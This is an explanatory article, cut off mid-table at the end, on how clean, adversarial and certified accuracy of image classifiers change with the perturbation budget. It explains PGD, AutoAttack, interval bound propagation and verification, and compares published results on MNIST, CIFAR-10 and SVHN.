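# Clean, adversarial and certified accuracy of image classifiers as the perturbation budget grows

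## What do clean, adversarial and certified accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. The network receives the image as a list of pixel values. An affine layer multiplies that list by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b to each result. Between affine layers, a simple non-linear function is applied to each number separately. This is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class, and the network returns the class with the highest logit.

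Networks that label ordinary images almost perfectly can fail on images that someone has altered on purpose, which researchers call adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that labelled 99.2% of unseen handwritten digits correctly. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the network's accuracy fell to 6.4%. In photographs, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

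Clean accuracy measures how well a network classifies unmodified images. Adversarial accuracy is based on an attack, which searches for an altered image that the network gets wrong. Certified accuracy is based on a verifier, which tries to prove that no such image exists. The three scores can differ widely for the same network.

### The ℓ∞ ball and the usual budgets

Both tests need a rule for which alterations count. The commonest rule sets a perturbation budget ε, or radius: no single pixel value may change by more than ε on the 0 to 1 scale. The images that satisfy the rule form the ℓ∞ ball around the original image x:

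B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j }

The ℓ∞ norm measures a change to an image by its largest entry, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image is a box. An attacker may change all the pixel values at once and in different directions, as long as each stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1.

The rule is a crude stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Mądry and colleagues themselves want fuller notions of similarity. Shifting a digit one pixel to the left hardly alters its look, but it changes many pixel values by nearly 1, which puts the shifted image far outside the ball. The rule's advantages are that it is exact and easy to compute with.

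Most published comparisons use one of three datasets. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used the budgets below, which have become customary.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Test images | Usual budgets ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28 × 28, greyscale | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
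| CIFAR-10 | photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 2/255, 8/255 |
| SVHN | digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32, colour | 10 | about 26,000 | 0.01 |

Budgets are often written as fractions of 255 because image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows a change of eight brightness levels, and 0.3 on MNIST allows about 76. Classifiers can tolerate such a large budget on MNIST because its pixels are mostly close to pure black or pure white. After a change of 0.3, a white stroke pixel is still at about 0.7 or above, and a black background pixel is at about 0.3 or below. With a budget of 0.5 or more, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than always naming one class.

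### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Papers also call it standard, natural or nominal accuracy.

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly at every point of the ball. Nobody can check every point for all but small networks, because a ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. Researchers therefore use adversarial accuracy as an upper bound and certified accuracy as a lower bound. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a particular attack, which should be named alongside the figure. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier has proved that the label is correct throughout the ball. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods for training provably robust networks, Mao, Balauca and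 Vechev (2025) require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never certifies an image that is not robust.

Take one network, one test set and one ε, and go through the images one at a time. If a sound verifier has certified an image, the network labels it correctly throughout the ball. If the network labels it correctly throughout the ball, no attack confined to the ball can succeed on it. Every certified image is therefore a robust image, and every robust image survives the attack. Counting them gives

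certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

True robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the perturbation ball includes the original image. Adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy either, because by convention an image that the network mislabels before any attack counts as an error, even if some perturbation would correct the label.

This ordering holds however good the attack or the verifier is; their quality affects only the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.3, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists 98.38% clean accuracy, 93.96% accuracy under attack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy lies within a 0.64-point range. The ordering is not guaranteed when the accuracies come from different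 networks or budgets. Papers often report errors instead, each equal to 100% minus the matching accuracy, which reverses the inequalities and makes verified error the largest.

A larger perturbation ball contains the smaller one, so a fixed network's true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. Measured adversarial accuracy should do the same. If it rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it had already found at the smaller one.

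### A network small enough to check by hand

The margin m is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. The network is right when m is positive. Consider a network with two inputs whose margin is

m = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and let the point under test be (0, 0), where m = 1. (These inputs may be negative, unlike pixel values.) One of the two ReLUs is always zero and the other equals the distance between the inputs, so m = 1 − |x₁ − x₂|. The inputs differ most when one goes up by ε and the other down by ε. The worst margin in the ball is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the point is robust for every ε below 0.5.

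Real networks offer no such shortcut, and the methods below are different ways of doing without it.

### Attacks: PGD and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. It needs full access to the network and searches the ball for an image with a high loss, the number that training lowers and that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The form that Mądry and colleagues made standard runs as follows.

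1. Start from a random image inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The weights stay fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip each value back to within ε of the original, and to the range 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then look at the label. If it is still correct, start again from another random image or give up.

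Each step computes x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the clipping, α is the step size and L is the loss. For training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. It produced the drop to 6.4% above.

Suppose an attack on the two-input network with ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2 starts at the random point (0.1, −0.05), where the margin is 0.85. Since x₁ is the larger input, the margin falls if x₁ grows and x₂ shrinks. The attack moves to (0.3, −0.25) and then to (0.5, −0.45), with margins of 0.45 and 0.05. The next step overshoots to (0.7, −0.65), and clipping returns it to (0.6, −0.6), where the margin is −0.2 and the network misclassifies the input. With ε = 0.3, the same run ends in the corner (0.3, −0.3) at a margin of 0.4, and further steps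 don't lower it. The random start matters because both ReLUs are at their kink at exactly (0, 0), where common software sets the gradient to zero, so an attack that began there would never move.

A failed attack does not prove that an image has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that there could be isolated adversarial images that gradient steps seldom reach. Measured accuracy also depends on the number of steps and starts. One of their MNIST networks kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. Gowal and colleagues attacked an image of an eight at ε = 0.1 with 200 PGD steps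 and 10 restarts, and the network still classified it as an eight. Exhaustive search then found an image within the same budget that the network classified as a two.

Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. The best step size differs between networks, and with a fixed one the loss soon stops rising, however many steps PGD takes. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant leaves every label the same, but it pushes the network's confidence in the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so a fragile network looks robust. On one CIFAR-10 network, dividing the logits by a constant before attacking gave a much lower and more accurate score.

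Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. It begins with a step of 2ε and at set checkpoints halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the gap between the top logits by another gap between logits, so that rescaling cancels out. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
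- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random, keeps what helps and uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack counts an image as lost if any of its four attacks succeeds on it. Combining attacks can lower the measured accuracy even when their individual scores are similar, because they often succeed on different images. Across 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence. Like any other adversarial score, its result is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the search can miss successful attacks.

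### Interval bound propagation

A certificate has to cover every image in the ball at once. The cheapest way to get one is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which carries a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues write the two bounds as a centre μ, halfway between them, and a radius r, half the distance between them. At the input the centre is the image itself and every radius is ε. An affine layer then gives

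new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The absolute value comes from a worst-case argument. Output i is a sum of terms Wᵢⱼzⱼ plus a constant, and each zⱼ may lie anywhere within rⱼ of its centre. The sum is largest when every zⱼ moves in the direction that makes its own term grow, and the total movement is then the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. ReLU is simpler. It never decreases as its input increases, so the new bounds are just ReLU of the old lower bound and ReLU of the old upper bound.

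At the output, the verifier certifies the image if the lower bound for the correct class is higher than the upper bound for every other class. Gowal and colleagues tighten this test slightly by merging the last affine layer with the subtraction of one logit from another, which bounds the margin directly. The computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

For the two-input network, the first layer computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. Both have centre 0 and radius ε + ε = 2ε, so after ReLU both lie between 0 and 2ε. The final layer subtracts both from 1, so IBP's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 4ε, which is 2ε below the true worst case of 1 − 2ε. IBP's bounds are correct for each neuron separately, but they don't account for the relation between the neurons. The calculation assumes both ReLUs can reach 2ε together, although one is always zero when the other is positive.

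A network with only one ReLU has no such relation to lose. For 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1, an example from the CTBENCH paper by Mao and colleagues, IBP returns the exact range, 0 to 2. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-layer example where IBP is not exact. The wrong class's logit minus the right class's never exceeds −0.3, so the network is robust on the whole box, but IBP's upper bound on that difference is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify the robustness.

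### Linear relaxations

A linear relaxation keeps part of the relation between neurons. If a ReLU's input z is positive for every image in the ball, or negative for every image, the ReLU is linear over the ball and needs no approximation. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some images in the ball and off for others. If z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph is the triangle defined by y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where y is the output. Replacing each unstable ReLU with its triangle turns finding the lowest possible margin into a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) built certificates on a convex set of this kind, which contains every output the ball can produce. If the correct class wins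 everywhere in that set, it wins for every image in the ball.

In the two-input network l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the upper sides of the two triangles are (z + 2ε)/2 and (−z + 2ε)/2, with z = x₁ − x₂. Because the z in one bound cancels the −z in the other, they always add up to 2ε, and the relaxation proves a margin of at least 1 − 2ε, which is exact. Such cancellation is rare in larger networks. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in every case it covered, even the best relaxation built layer by layer in this way failed to give tight bounds. One could instead relax the whole network at once, but according to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), finding the tightest such relaxation is no easier than solving the original problem.

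### Complete verifiers, and why exact answers are hard

A complete verifier settles every case if it has unlimited time. Once each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact answer. In the two-input network, only two cases matter. The margin is 1 − (x₁ − x₂) where x₁ is larger and 1 − (x₂ − x₁) where x₂ is larger, and the minimum in both is 1 − 2ε. With n unstable ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations. Branch and bound, as in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), is designed to avoid checking most of them. It first computes a quick bound for the whole ball. If that bound is inconclusive, it splits the problem into one part with a chosen ReLU on and another with it off, and drops any part whose bound already proves the label. Mixed-integer programming represents each ReLU's state with a variable that must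 be 0 or 1 and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver.

The doubling has a reason behind it. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of logic, into a question about a ReLU network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C", where the letters are true-or-false variables or their negations, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. Give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

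1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Add up the results for k clauses, and the sum reaches k exactly when every clause is true. "Can any input in this box bring the output up to k?" is a verification question. A method that answered all such questions quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. This is what it means to call exact verification NP-hard.

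The proof has to rule out input values like 0.5, but the original version failed to do so. For each input, Katz and colleagues added the term ReLU(η − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + η), with η a small constant, and required it to lie between 0 and η. At x = 0.5 both ReLUs output 0, so the term is 0 and meets the requirement. Requiring the term to equal η exactly would leave only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, fixed the construction and a separate gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. They also showed that the hardness result still holds for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

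They also show that exact verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. In practice, the unstable ReLUs are the ones that slow verification. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so raising ε can make stable neurons unstable but never the reverse. For a given network, the number of cases to split therefore never falls as the budget grows.

NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every network, unless P = NP. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) derived a nearly exponential lower limit on running time, even for approximate answers, from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The hypothesis is false, as Cook (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, so that limit is no longer established. The 2018 paper's other theorem still stands because it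 assumes only that P and NP differ. It concerns a different measure of change, the sum of all the pixel changes, and shows that no polynomial-time method can guarantee to find the smallest successful change even to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons. The refutation does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

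### The same point at four budgets

The two-input network now has an exact answer and two bounds at every budget.

| ε | Exact worst margin | Triangle relaxation | IBP | What happens at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | IBP certifies |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | IBP certifies |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | the attack fails, and so does IBP |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 | the attack succeeds |

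If the point were a test image, at ε = 0.3 it would count toward adversarial accuracy and true robust accuracy, but not toward certified accuracy under IBP. The same is true at every ε from 0.25 up to 0.5. A verifier using the triangle relaxation, or a complete verifier, would certify the point throughout that range with no change to the network. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier. Gowal and colleagues found that it varies greatly with the verifier, so although they trained with IBP, they computed their published scores for the three datasets with a mixed-integer solver.

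### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. To make a network robust, one would like to minimise the loss at the worst image in each ball:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max { L(θ, x′, y) : x′ in B(x, ε) }

Mądry and colleagues made this min-max problem central to the subject. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would have to do it many times for every image. In practice, trainers estimate it from below or from above.

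Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss within the perturbation ball from below. For each image, it runs PGD and takes the loss at the altered image PGD finds. This loss cannot exceed the maximum because the altered image lies in the ball. Training then updates the weights to reduce this loss. Danskin's theorem justifies the update when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds here, since PGD is approximate and ReLU is not differentiable at zero, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

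Certified training mostly uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the perturbation ball. With interval bound propagation (IBP), it computes the loss from worst-case logits, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class. Cross-entropy increases when an incorrect class's logit rises relative to the correct class's, so this loss is at least as high as the loss at any point in the ball.

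The two-input network at ε = 0.3 illustrates both estimates of the worst-case loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.31 at the original point and 0.51 at the true worst case, where m = 0.4. An attack that stopped early at (0.2, −0.2), where m = 0.6, would give 0.44. IBP, which bounds m below by −0.2, gives 0.80. On this point, adversarial training with that attack would minimize a loss slightly below the true worst case, while certified training would minimize one well above it. The excess comes from the looseness of the bound and corresponds to no image within the perturbation budget.

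Gowal and colleagues minimise κ times the loss on the unmodified image plus (1 − κ) times the IBP loss. They start with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ, typically to 1/2, while raising ε to its final value, the training radius. This can differ from the test radius, the ε used to evaluate the network later. Their best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.1 had a training radius of 0.2.

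## How do the three errors move as the budget grows on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN?

Researchers can increase the perturbation budget ε in two ways. If they test one trained network at larger values of ε, its adversarial and verified errors rise, but its clean error stays the same because the test on unmodified images doesn't involve ε. If they train a new network for each budget, all three errors may rise. Published tables often mix the two, so a flat clean-error column doesn't necessarily show that networks can be made more robust without raising clean error.

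### The 2018 sweep

Gowal and colleagues compared four training methods on all three datasets and republished the results at a 2019 conference as *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. The methods were standard training, adversarial training with seven PGD steps, IBP, and the method from *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which trains on an upper bound from a linear relaxation. They used three convolutional networks with about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden neurons.

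Wong and colleagues' relaxation required too much computation for the largest network. On the smallest one, a single pass through the MNIST training images took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with IBP, 8.5 with adversarial training and two minutes with the relaxation. IBP is fast but unstable early in training, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, attribute to its very loose bounds at that stage. Gowal and colleagues found that they had to increase ε slowly during training. Without this, no network trained for MNIST at ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, the score for labelling every test image a one.

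Adversarial error was measured with 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts. For verified error, a mixed-integer solver had ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, a linear relaxation was tried, and the image counted as an error if neither method could determine whether it was robust. The verified errors may therefore be slightly too high. The solver ran out of time more often at larger budgets. On the small MNIST networks trained with Wong and colleagues' method, it did so on 3 of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.1, on 18 at 0.2 and on 58 at 0.3.

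| Dataset and test radius | Training method (training radius) | Clean error, % | PGD error, % | Verified error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.65 | 27.72 | – |
| | Adversarial (0.2) | 0.59 | 1.34 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues (0.1) | 1.08 | 2.89 | 3.01 |
| | IBP (0.2) | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.23 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Standard | 0.65 | 99.57 | – |
| | Adversarial (0.4) | 0.70 | 2.39 | – |
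| | Wong and colleagues (0.2) | 3.22 | 6.93 | 7.27 |
| | IBP (0.4) | 1.66 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Standard | 0.65 | 99.63 | – |
| | Adversarial (0.4) | 0.70 | 3.73 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues (0.3) | 13.52 | 26.16 | 26.92 |
| | IBP (0.4) | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.05 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Standard | 0.65 | 99.64 | – |
| | Adversarial (0.4) | 0.70 | 5.52 | – |
| | IBP (0.4) | 1.66 | 10.34 | 14.88 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 16.66 | 87.24 | – |
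| | Adversarial (2/255) | 15.54 | 42.01 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues (2/255) | 36.01 | 45.11 | 49.96 |
| | IBP (2/255) | 29.84 | 45.09 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 16.66 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| | Adversarial (8/255) | 20.33 | 75.95 | – |
| | Wong and colleagues (8/255) | 71.03 | 78.14 | 79.21 |
| | IBP (8/255) | 50.51 | 65.23 | 67.96 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Standard | 5.13 | 94.14 | – |
| | Adversarial (0.01) | 6.18 | 29.06 | – |
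| | Wong and colleagues (0.01) | 18.10 | 32.41 | 37.96 |
| | IBP (0.01) | 14.82 | 32.46 | 37.60 |

A dash means that the solver could prove nothing useful in the time allowed, so the PGD error is the only bound on the network's true robust error. Each row gives the training radius that produced the lowest verified error, or the lowest PGD error where there is a dash. Because this choice uses the same test errors that the table reports, every method looks slightly better than it should. The IBP radii for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are also effectively rounded, because Gowal and colleagues trained those networks at a radius 10% above the test radius, according to the appendix.

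### One network, harder tests

The standard MNIST network shows the most abrupt growth of the first kind. It mislabels 0.65% of clean digits, but under PGD attack its error rises to 27.72% at ε = 0.1 and 99.57% at ε = 0.2.

With robust training, error rises more gradually as the budget grows. The IBP network trained at 0.4 has a clean error of 1.66% and is tested at radii 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. From 0.2 to 0.4, its PGD error rises from 3.90% to 10.34% and its verified error from 4.48% to 14.88%. Both rise faster at larger radii, with verified error increasing by 3.57 points from 0.2 to 0.3 and by 6.83 points from 0.3 to 0.4. The adversarially trained network, also trained at 0.4, has a clean error of 0.70%, and its error under attack rises from 2.39% to 5.52%.

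The clean error is the same at 0.2 and 0.4 because the same network happened to give the best result at 0.2, and its clean error already reflected the accuracy lost to robustness at 0.4. The constant clean errors therefore don't show that robustness at 0.4 requires no more loss of clean accuracy than robustness at 0.2.

The solver lowered verified error more on some networks than on others. On the MNIST network trained at 0.4, the verified errors from IBP's bounds alone were within 0.16 points of the solver's at all three test radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP's bounds gave 68.44% and the solver gave 67.96%. The gap was much larger at 2/255, where they gave 55.88% and 49.98%. On SVHN they gave 39.35% and 37.60%. Training for a large radius evidently produced networks on which IBP's bound was almost exact. At small radii, reporting only IBP's bound can understate certified accuracy by several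 points.

### A new network for each budget

CIFAR-10 shows the second kind of growth, because Gowal and colleagues trained separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255. Between those budgets, clean error rose from 15.54% to 20.33% with adversarial training, from 29.84% to 50.51% with IBP, and from 36.01% to 71.03% with Wong and colleagues' method. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so the clean, adversarial and verified errors of a program that always answers "cat" are all 90% at every budget. The network trained with Wong and colleagues' method at 8/255 is not far from that, with a verified error of 79.21%.

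On MNIST, the clean error of Wong and colleagues' method rises from 1.08% at a radius of 0.1 to 3.22% at 0.2 and 13.52% at 0.3. This is partly because the relaxation gets looser as ε grows. More neurons become unstable, the triangles that replace their ReLUs get bigger, and the slack from one layer widens the ranges in the next. Training can reduce the resulting loss by making the network less sensitive to its input, but a network that responds too little to its input has trouble distinguishing similar digits, such as fours and nines.

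*Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2019) plots the radius that this kind of relaxation can certify against ε, for one MNIST image and one fixed network. The certified radius rose with ε to a peak. Past the peak, the bounds were so loose that the method certified nothing, even though the image was robust to smaller changes. The paper describes Wong and colleagues' training as over-regularising, meaning that it restrains the network more than the task requires.

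Loose bounds can't fully explain the loss of clean accuracy, though. IBP's bounds are generally looser than a linear relaxation's, yet IBP lost far less clean accuracy on MNIST. Network size doesn't explain the difference either. Even the smallest IBP network had a clean error of 4.59% in the comparison at a budget of 0.3, about a third of the 13.52% above.

The verified errors in older papers also depend on the verifier used. Wong and colleagues reported a verified error of 43.10% on MNIST at 0.3, with a clean error of 14.87%. Gowal and colleagues retrained with the same method, used the solver, and got a verified error of 26.92%. The clean errors are close, so much of the 16-point improvement probably came from the better verifier rather than a better network.

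### Why train for more than the test requires?

In the IBP rows for MNIST, the training radius exceeds the test radius at every budget below 0.4. Adversarial training gave the same pattern. Gowal and colleagues report that a larger training radius produces networks that generalise better, but do not explain why.

A plausible explanation is that robustness, like accuracy, carries over imperfectly from training images to new ones. A network trained to give the same prediction within 0.2 of each training digit may do so only within 0.15 of an unfamiliar digit, which then counts as an error at a test radius of 0.2. Training at a radius of 0.4 provides a margin for this reduction.

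Training at a larger radius than the one tested lowers clean accuracy. This can leave the network with a higher verified error than one trained for the test radius, because verified error is never lower than clean error. The IBP network trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean error of 50.51%, so its verified error at 2/255 is at least 50.51%. The network trained for 2/255 has a lower verified error at that radius, 49.98%.

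The same reasoning explains why Wong and colleagues' method did best on MNIST with equal training and test radii. The network listed for 0.2 has a clean error of 3.22%, above the 3.01% verified error of the network trained and tested at 0.1. The network listed for 0.3 has a clean error of 13.52%, above the 7.27% verified error of the one trained and tested at 0.2. With IBP on MNIST, raising the training radius from 0.2 to 0.4 increased clean error only from 1.06% to 1.66%, so training at a radius larger than the test radius added little clean error.

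Gowal and colleagues tried only four training radii on MNIST: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The networks tested at 0.4 were therefore never trained at a larger radius, which may partly explain the steep rise in error there. Training at 0.45 or 0.5 might have reduced that error or ruined the clean accuracy.

### Larger networks

IBP performed considerably better with larger networks. The figures below, from the appendix of Gowal and colleagues' paper, are clean, PGD and verified error, in that order.

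| Test radius | Small network, % | Medium network, % | Large network, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.39 / 2.91 / 2.97 | 1.06 / 2.11 / 2.23 | 1.07 / 1.89 / 2.32 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4.59 / 9.09 / 10.25 | 2.70 / 7.98 / 9.74 | 1.66 / 6.12 / 8.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.54 / 53.95 / 56.43 | 37.28 / 51.73 / 54.78 | 29.84 / 45.09 / 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.63 / 70.42 / 72.93 | 58.23 / 69.72 / 72.33 | 50.51 / 65.23 / 67.96 |

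On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the medium network was large enough, and its verified error was lower than the large network's by nine images in 10,000. At ε = 0.3, the large network's clean error was little more than a third of the small one's. On CIFAR-10, using a larger network lowered clean error by about ten points at both budgets. Gowal and colleagues noticed that robust training left the first layer's filters mostly empty. They inferred that IBP uses only part of a network's capacity and so needs a larger network to do the same job.

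In Wong and colleagues' own published results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the relaxation gave a higher clean error with the medium network (80.56%) than with the small one (72.24%).

In the main table, network size and training budget also change from row to row. The 0.1 row for IBP comes from a medium network trained at 0.2, and the 0.3 row from a large network trained at 0.4. Clean error rises by 0.60 points between these two rows, less than it would have if the network size were fixed. For the medium network alone, it rises by 1.64 points, from 1.06% to 2.70%.

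### The CTBENCH re-measurement

Comparisons across papers are also weakened because new methods tend to be compared with old baselines at their old settings. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to fix this. They trained every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network, which has more than 10 million parameters, and tuned each method. They also fixed some faults in earlier code for batch normalisation, a step that rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. In several implementations, those statistics changed partway through a training step, so the clean loss and the robust loss were computed on slightly different networks.

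Tuning appears to have mattered more than the repairs, at least for IBP on MNIST at 0.3, the only case where Mao and colleagues tried to separate the two. The best published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new code gave 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% with new ones. Mao and colleagues warn that the separation is not clean, because the repairs made some of the new settings possible. The earlier figures also had an advantage because they were the best of three runs, whereas CTBENCH used one fixed random seed for its main results.

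To certify an image, they tried IBP first, then a linear relaxation, then a complete verifier called MN-BAB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. To measure adversarial accuracy, they used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, and PGD together with the counterexample search that MN-BAB runs as it splits cases on the others. They judge the two approaches about equally strong, with PGD and MN-BAB slightly stronger on certified networks.

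The table gives clean, certified and adversarial accuracy, in that order. PGD and EDAC are adversarial training methods; EDAC is a newer variant that generalises better. CROWN-IBP bounds the intermediate layers with IBP and the final layer with a linear relaxation. SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP combine attacks with interval bounds.

| Method | MNIST 0.1, % | MNIST 0.3, % | CIFAR-10 2/255, % | CIFAR-10 8/255, % |
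|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 / 98.97 | 99.43 / ≈0 / 93.83 | 88.67 / ≈0 / 72.41 | 78.71 / ≈0 / 35.93 |
| EDAC | 99.58 / ≈0 / 98.95 | 99.51 / ≈0 / 95.02 | 89.18 / ≈0 / 72.42 | 78.95 / ≈0 / 42.48 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 / 98.27 | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 / 98.23 | 98.48 / 93.90 / 94.29 | 67.60 / 57.11 / 57.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 / 32.77 |
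| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 / 98.47 | 98.66 / 93.68 / 94.46 | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 / 98.58 | 98.56 / 93.95 / 94.66 | 74.44 / 61.27 / 62.62 | 49.96 / 35.25 / 35.69 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 / 98.50 | 98.74 / 93.64 / 94.36 | 77.05 / 64.21 / 66.09 | 51.49 / 35.11 / 35.54 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 / 98.44 | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 |

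With standard training, the same network reaches 99.50% clean accuracy on MNIST and 91.27% on CIFAR-10. An entry of "≈0" means that Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images and stopped after it certified none of them in time. The entry reflects the verifier's limits and doesn't show how many images are robust.

CTBENCH still trained above the test radius, but only at the small budgets. For MNIST at 0.1, it trained all eight methods at 0.2. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it tried training radii up to 1.5 times the test radius. SABR and STAPS did best when trained at 3/255, and IBP did best at 2/255. For MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it trained at the test radius.

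### What held up and what reversed

Converting the new accuracies to errors puts the two sets of measurements side by side. The earlier figure comes first in each cell.

| Setting | Training method | Clean error, % | Adversarial error, % | Verified error, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 1.06 → 1.13 | 2.11 → 1.73 | 2.23 → 1.74 |
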